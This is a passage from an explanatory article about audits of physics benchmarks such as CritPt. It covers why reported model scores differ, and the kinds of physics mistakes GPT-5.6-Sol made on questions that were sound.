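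Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in how the two groups ran and marked the test. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official grader rejects correct answers, as the graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics did. The official key could also contain mistakes. Tools may well have helped GPT-5.6-Sol, which worked in OpenAI's coding agent during the audit, whereas Artificial Analysis ran the original test without any agent software. Tools don't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 18% to 55%, because it had none in the audit.

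The audit's own answers may also be wrong. Only one specialist worked on each CritPt problem, and the rules allowed AI assistance as long as the specialist verified the result. A specialist who relied on a model for part of a derivation might have accepted its mistake and then marked answers with the same mistake correct. Submitting the audited answers to the official server would at least have shown how much they disagree with the official key, but the paper reports no such test.

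Two other corrections of CritPt support the general finding. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. The CritPt team has also released a revised version, CritPt v2, to fix underspecified statements, errors and typos. CritPt v2 lets models run code, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology.

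| Version of CritPt | Reported | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 70 problems | by September 2026 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% |
| Original, 70 problems | late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7% |
| Yale audit, 54 problems | September 2026 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.5% |
| v2, hardest 40 problems | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| v2, hardest 40 problems | October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% |
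| v2, hardest 40 problems | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% |

The v2 scores leave out 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If GPT-6 Astra also solved those 30, its score on the full set would be (30 + 0.72 × 40)/70, or about 84%. Sous reports that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher on the original version than GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 32%. This difference is the best evidence that the original scores were far too low, because the people who wrote the problems also corrected them and marked the answers on their own server. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the code tool.

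The October scores may have changed a little, because in November 2026 the CritPt team made the grading more robust and Artificial Analysis marked all the models again. The original version now barely measures progress. In late November its leader was only about three points ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same at its two highest reasoning settings.

### Mistakes on sound questions

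Ansari and colleagues also found that, after the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two correct answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Nineteen of the 45 came from Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers had never checked at least seven of those 19, so a few may be flawed too.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a related question. One problem involves diagrams from quantum field theory, each of which has a number called a symmetry factor. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors: 48, 16 and 128. The question asks for their sum, which is 192, but the model added their reciprocals:

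1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 ≈ 0.09

Physicists normally divide a diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so a calculation usually needs the factor's reciprocal. The model may have answered the more familiar question, as earlier models did in the exams at University College London. In a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, one of them used a wavelength that the question told it not to use.

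Other answers held for only some of the cases that the question allowed. In a CMT-Benchmark question, the model accepted a claim that a material is superconducting, but the question allows the parameter *t*, which describes how easily electrons hop between sites, to be zero. Electrons can still form pairs when *t* = 0, but they can't move from site to site, so the material does not superconduct. A similar mistake on a CritPt problem had larger consequences. The model ignored the complex phase of the numbers that describe how particles respond to light, and ignoring it can reverse the sign of the predicted interaction between the particles.

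The model also applied correct results where they did not hold. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path until one of them hits the ground, and GPT-5.6-Sol used this fact to work out where they land. But the fragments can land at different times, in which case their landing points don't give the position of the centre of mass at any one moment.

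Suppose, for example, that a shell is moving horizontally at 10 m/s at a height of 20 metres when it splits into two equal parts. One part starts downwards at 15 m/s and the other upwards at 15 m/s, and both keep the horizontal speed. With *g* = 10 m/s², the first lands after one second, 10 metres away horizontally, and the second after four seconds, 40 metres away, so the midpoint is at 25 metres. The unbroken shell would have landed after two seconds, at 20 metres, so the shortcut puts the midpoint five metres short.

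In another problem, three of the four attempts included a minus sign from a published paper that calculates a slightly different quantity. The paper is correct, but its sign does not belong in this calculation.

In all these cases, GPT-5.6-Sol had learned the relevant physics but did not check its answer against the exact wording or conditions of the question. A student who couldn't do the calculation could still catch some of these mistakes by rereading the question. Ansari and colleagues don't say how many of the 45 questions fit each pattern, so it isn't clear which kind of mistake is most common.

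### What the audited questions leave out

The audit excluded every question with an image, including 28 from Humanity's Last Exam and 549 of the 1,401 in PRISM-Physics, so it doesn't measure how many points models lose when they have to read figures. It also marked only final answers, so right answers reached by wrong reasoning counted as correct.

More importantly, every question told the model what to calculate. Sous argues that the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculation is worth doing. In 1983, for example, Robert Laughlin couldn't calculate the fractional quantum Hall effect directly because it involves too many interacting electrons. He guessed a formula for their joint state that had the right symmetry, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. In Sous's experience, models working on a research project still lose track of earlier results, make inconsistent choices and often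 fail to identify the next step.

Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Similar agents had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but these made much less progress and did not fully solve any. The paper does not name the problems or say how long the agents worked on them, so the result is only a rough indication of the models' limits. It also cites other work in which models helped derive new physics results with expert guidance or outside checks.

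Terminal-Bench-Science comes closer to testing research work. It has 70 tasks based on real scientific practice, 17 of them in the physical sciences, and an agent passes a task only if its work passes every check. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in October 2026, at 63%. But experts chose these tasks too, so the agents did not have to find a problem worth solving.
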